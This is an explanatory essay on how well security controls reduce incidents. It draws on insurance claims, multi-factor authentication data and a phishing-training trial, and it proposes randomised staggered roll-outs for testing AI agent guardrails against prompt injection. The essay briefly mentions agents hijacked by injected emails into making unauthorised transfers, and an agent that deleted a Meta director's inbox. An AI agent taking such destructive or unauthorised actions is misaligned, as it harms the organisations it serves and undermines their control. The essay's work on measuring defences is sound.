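Company size could explain the whole difference. Suppose 0.25% of large companies and 0.05% of small ones make a claim, whatever email they use. If 70% of Exchange users, 45% of Microsoft cloud users and 10% of Google users are large, the three claim rates are exactly 0.19%, 0.14% and 0.07%. These shares are invented, but another study in the meta-review found that revenue was the best predictor of claims.

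A second insurer, Coalition, found that among companies with revenue above $100 million, those with their own Exchange server were 260% more likely to make a claim. This makes it less likely that company size explains the whole difference, although companies that still run their own server may also be slower to update their other software. For virtual private networks (VPNs), which give staff remote access, Coalition found three times the claims rate at companies with exposed Fortinet devices. BitSight, a security ratings company, found 2.6 times the rate of ransomware at companies using Pulse Secure.

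The figures for email servers and VPNs may not carry over to guardrails. Email servers and VPNs are part of a company's basic infrastructure, while guardrails are bought specifically for security, and Woods and Seymour found the weakest evidence for products of that kind. The studies could rarely compare types of security product, let alone individual ones. How a company implemented a control seemed to matter more than whether it had one.

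Part of the reason is that researchers study what they can see. They can scan the internet for an exposed mail server, but they can't see from outside whether a company checks its agent's tool calls. They have to ask the company, and the answers are often crude. *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (Nurse, Axon and colleagues, 2020) describes a focus group of 12 insurance professionals, who said they often have only a short form for smaller customers. One form included a question about whether the company ran security tests every quarter, so a company that tested every month might have to answer no.

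Asking companies only whether they have a guardrail would have the same weakness. Suppose a working guardrail cuts the yearly incident rate from 2% to 1%, but only half the companies that answer "yes" have switched on its checks. Their average rate is then 1.5%, so the guardrail appears to reduce incidents by 25% rather than 50%.

### Why authentication protects accounts better than companies

Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, when someone logs in. A study of Microsoft accounts found that it reduced the risk of compromise by 99%. But in Marsh's data it had the smallest effect of the eleven controls, with claims about 31% lower. A similar gap could appear between a guardrail's results in tests and its effect on a company's incidents, so the possible explanations are worth testing.

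Woods and Seymour suggest uneven roll-out as one explanation for the gap. If attackers picked accounts at random, a company that put a second factor on 90% of its accounts would still prevent about 89% of account compromises. To get a reduction of only 31%, it would have to leave more than two thirds of its accounts unprotected, which seems too many. But an attacker who tries every account at a company with 1,000 employees will find the 100 without a second factor. Uneven roll-out can therefore explain most of the gap if attackers are persistent, but very little if they give up after one attempt.

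Marsh's customers may also face more skilled attackers. In a study of Google accounts, prompts on a user's device stopped 94% of attacks that relied on phishing and 76% of targeted attacks. So more skilled attackers reduce the benefit, but 76% is still far above 31%.

A simpler possibility is that the two numbers measure different things. Authentication can prevent only the claims that begin with a stolen login. If 31% of claims began that way, a measure that stopped 99% of them would reduce all claims by about 31%, and the two studies would agree. This is a guess, because Marsh's result doesn't show the true share. But any study that measured a guardrail's effect on all security incidents would likewise find a smaller effect than the guardrail has on the incidents it can prevent.

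There is also good evidence of confounding. Among organisations hit by ransomware, 69% of those with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. Multi-factor authentication can't restore encrypted files, so it probably didn't cause the difference. Organisations that use it are presumably better prepared in other ways, such as in how they recover their systems.

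However, this kind of confounding makes the puzzle harder to explain. If better-prepared companies are more likely to use authentication, their claims should be lower for other reasons too, and the true effect would be even smaller than 31%. Confounding could hide a large benefit only if it worked in the other direction, with companies adopting authentication because attackers target them more. This does happen; Woods and Seymour note that financial firms use the best controls and still suffer many attacks.

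The ransom result suggests a check for guardrails. Researchers could compare users and non-users on an outcome that the guardrail can't affect, such as break-ins through unpatched servers. Suppose companies with a guardrail had 50% fewer attacks through their agents, but also 30% fewer of these break-ins. If better general security reduced both by the same proportion, the guardrail itself reduced attacks by about 29%, because 0.5 / 0.7 is about 0.71. That assumption may be wrong, but a large difference in the unrelated outcome would still suggest that the two groups differ in more than their use of the guardrail.

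Woods and Seymour accept that most of the studies show only correlation, but they argue that people can take this objection too far, and that correlation is a reliable guide when technical understanding supports it. Hardening and fast updates do well in study after study, and it is easy to explain why closing an entry point or repairing a flaw would stop an attacker. Woods and Seymour also find it reassuring that the data favours routine work that is hard to sell, even though companies published most of it.

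This is a reasonable argument for acting on the evidence about updates. For guardrails, there is a technical explanation of why they should work, but studies haven't repeatedly found that organisations using them have fewer incidents. The authentication puzzle also shows that a good explanation isn't enough to predict the size of an effect. It is easy to understand why a second factor stops someone with a stolen password, but a buyer who expected 99% fewer claims would have been badly wrong.

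### A randomised trial of phishing training

Random assignment removes confounding, and at least one large organisation has used it to test a security measure. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses an eight-month trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a healthcare provider in California.

The organisation sent each employee one simulated phishing email a month. Employees who clicked the link saw a different page depending on their group:

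1. The control group saw an ordinary error page with no training.
2. Two groups saw general advice on phishing, one as a plain page and the other as an interactive exercise.
3. Two more groups saw advice about the exact email that had fooled them, again as a plain page or an exercise.

Each of the five groups had about 3,950 people, who stayed in the same group throughout. The team also varied the order of the ten emails, because some were much more convincing than others. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a request to reset their Outlook password, but 31% clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy. Without a control group, an organisation that sent the vacation email first and the password email later could have credited its training with the large drop in clicks.

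On average, trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The control group's click rate averaged about 13.8% over the ten emails, so this was a relative reduction of about 12%. In a company of 1,000 people, about 121 would click on an email instead of 138, which would make little difference to an attacker who needs only one click.

A likely reason is that few people read the training. Over half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and fewer than a quarter of users formally completed the material. Those who finished the interactive exercises were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but Ho and colleagues warn that this may be a selection effect. The researchers randomly assigned people to a type of training, but people chose whether to finish it, and careful employees may be more likely to do so. Even within a randomised trial, comparing people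 who used a tool properly with those who didn't can reintroduce confounding.

The trial's result is much less favourable to training than some correlations are. Marsh's data links training to 43% fewer claims, and Ho and colleagues cite a study of 7,089 Korean organisations that found fewer incidents where staff spent more time on training. Confounding could explain the difference, but the trial also counted clicks on harmless emails rather than claims or incidents. Training could in principle reduce losses without reducing clicks, for example by getting staff to report suspicious messages sooner. Still, an earlier trial with 14,000 employees at another company found that this kind of training did not help and may have done some harm.

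The trial shows that an organisation can withhold a common security measure from some people at random without putting them in much danger. The simulated attacks were harmless, an ethics board reviewed the research, and the researchers received only anonymised data. Clicks were also common, with a median rate of about 10% per exercise, so the team calculated that about 2,700 people per group would be enough to detect a difference of five points. A trial that counted real incidents would need far more people because incidents are rarer than clicks.

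### What AI insurance claims show so far

In March 2026, Sanmi Koyejo, who leads Stanford's Trustworthy AI Research Lab, said that no large, long-term studies had compared incident rates between organisations that follow detailed technical standards for AI security and those that rely on general governance policies. He told Help Net Security, in the article *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up*, that the field was "too nascent for that kind of controlled comparison".

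Koyejo also co-founded Virtue AI, which sells AI security products. This makes his admission more credible, since a seller would benefit from citing such a study. His commercial interest gives more reason to doubt another part of the interview, where he compares technical controls for AI with multi-factor authentication. He says multi-factor authentication reduced breach risk in ways that general policies could not. That is true for individual accounts, but the evidence for whole organisations is much weaker.

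No study of the kind he described seems to have appeared since. Insurers may be the first to produce one, because they ask about a customer's controls before selling a policy and learn about the customer's losses afterwards. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body, argues that insurers have a better incentive than security vendors because they pay for the full range of losses, not just the failure of one product.

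At present, however, insurers have few losses to study. Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) found no losses from prompt injection, attacks on models or misuse of agents in the first half of 2026. Resilience insures large companies, with average revenue of $2.04 billion according to Risk & Insurance's *Human Error, Not AI Agents, Is Driving Cyber Losses So Far* (2026). If no company has a loss, those with and without guardrails have the same record, so comparing them can't show whether guardrails work. Six months without losses is also weak evidence that the risk is low. For 1,000 policies, it would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.6% a year. Resilience expects the first such claims to come.

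Claims data may also miss some attacks. Large companies often bear the first part of a loss themselves, so a $50,000 transfer by a hijacked agent may never become a claim. If it does, the insurer may record it as ordinary fraud. Chubb's *Risk Management* describes AI as multiplying existing risks, such as crime and cyber attacks, rather than creating new kinds of claim. An insurer that uses only its old categories couldn't separate fraud caused by injected emails from other fraud.

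Investigators may also be unable to tell whether AI caused a loss. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, the actuary James Li describes an agent that deleted a Meta director's inbox, and says it was hard to reconstruct what the agent had done and why. If companies with guardrails keep better logs, their insurers will attribute more losses to AI, and guardrails will again look less effective than they are.

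Resilience's finding and a survey by the broker Gallagher could easily both be correct, although they seem to contradict each other. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports that one in five insurance professionals in Gallagher's survey said their customers had already had losses linked to AI. Such losses include much more than attacks on agents, and a professional with many customers could say yes because of a single case. If each professional had 200 customers, the answers would imply that only about 0.11% of customers had suffered such a loss.

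Insurers' numbers are hard to compare. Resilience reports 45.9 claims per 100 policies, almost 400 times At-Bay's 0.12%. Resilience's customers are larger, but the two insurers must also be counting different things. Shares of losses can mislead too. In Resilience's data, the share caused by people believing a fraudulent message rose from 17.7% in the first half of 2024 to 85.3% two years later. Over the same period, the share that began with a supplier fell from 81.5% to 2.3%, because no large supplier had a comparable disaster. If the two categories don't overlap, fraudulent messages fell from about 96% to 87% of the losses that didn't begin with a supplier.

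### How a staggered roll-out would work

A vendor with thousands of customers could run a randomised trial of a guardrail without permanently denying it to anyone. New tools rarely reach every customer on the same day, so the vendor could decide the order by lottery and compare customers that have the guardrail with those still waiting.

In an invented example, a vendor divides 3,000 companies at random into three groups of 1,000 and switches on the guardrail for one more group each quarter. The guardrail halves the number of incidents, but attacks are becoming more common throughout the year:

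| Quarter | Incidents in group A | Incidents in group B | Incidents in group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7 (guardrail on) | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | 10 (on) | 10 (on) | 20 |
| 4 | 14 (on) | 14 (on) | 14 (on) |

If group A compared its fourth quarter with its first, it would find a 40% rise in incidents since it got the guardrail. Comparing the groups within each quarter gives the right answer, with 7 incidents against 14 in the second quarter and 10 against 20 in the third. The fourth quarter adds little, because no group is still waiting for the guardrail. Real counts would vary by chance, and with incident rates as low as those discussed earlier, the trial would need many more companies.

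Investigators should measure an outcome that is close to real harm and can be counted the same way at every company. One candidate is a confirmed unauthorised action that an attacker caused an agent to take, such as sending a file or a payment. Investigators could look for these actions in mail-server and payment records rather than the guardrail's own logs, without knowing which group a company is in. They should also count attacks that reach the company by other routes. Keeping the guardrail in shadow mode at the waiting companies would make the groups' records more alike.

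The researchers should compare companies by the date the lottery gave them, even if some switch the guardrail on late or turn it off because of false alarms. Comparing them by whether they used the guardrail would have the same problem as comparing employees who finished their phishing training with those who didn't. Including companies that turned it off makes the measured effect smaller, which is accurate because a guardrail prevents fewer incidents when many customers switch it off.

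Withholding protection would probably be the hardest part of the trial to justify. A customer that has paid for a guardrail won't want to wait nine months for it, and a vendor that believes in its product may feel obliged to protect everyone at once. The delay is easier to justify if the vendor can't set up every customer immediately anyway, or if waiting companies keep their existing protection and the trial tests an additional check. The trial would also need a rule for stopping early if one group did much worse.

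If no vendor will make customers wait, researchers could randomly offer some companies free help with installation. Suppose 60% of the companies that get the offer install the guardrail, compared with 20% of the others. The difference in incidents between the two groups would then be only 40% of the guardrail's effect, so the trial would need roughly six times as many companies as one that made some customers wait. But every company could still install the guardrail whenever it chose.

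Attackers could also distort the result by moving to companies that are still waiting for the guardrail. Suppose two groups of 1,000 companies would each have 20 incidents without it. One group gets the guardrail, and the attackers behind 10 of its incidents go to the other group instead. The trial would show 10 incidents with the guardrail and 30 without, an apparent reduction of 67%. The protected companies have half as many incidents as before, but the total is still 40. Once every company has the guardrail, the attackers have no easier target to move to, so the protected companies' gain may not last.

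Something like this seems to happen in conventional security. Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025) reports that as large companies got better at responding to ransomware, attackers increasingly stole data as well as locking it. The share of large claims that involved data theft rose from 25% in 2024 to 40% in the first half of 2025. It also reports that attackers are turning from well-protected large companies to smaller ones, and to firms in Asia and Latin America. These are an insurer's observations, and growth in the number of smaller companies with insurance could explain some of this pattern.

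A trial could measure how a guardrail affects companies without it by varying the share of companies in each industry that get it. If 20% of companies had the guardrail in some randomly chosen industries and 80% had it in others, researchers could compare the unprotected companies in the two groups. More incidents among unprotected companies in the 80% industries would suggest that attackers had moved to them, while fewer would suggest that attackers had given up on the industry. This would work only if attackers choose targets within an industry, because the comparison would miss those who move from, for example, retailers to hospitals.

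Finally, the guardrail would change during the trial, because the vendor can't leave a known gap open for a year for the sake of the experiment. The companies will also replace the models behind their agents. A new model that resists injections better would reduce incidents in every group, so the comparison within each quarter would remain fair, although the guardrail would have less to prevent. Updates to the guardrail are harder to handle, because companies that join later start with a newer version. The researchers could record every version and test the guardrail as the vendor maintains it, including how quickly the vendor responds to new attacks. The result wouldn't apply to any single version, but it would still be relevant to customers, who buy the updates along with the product.
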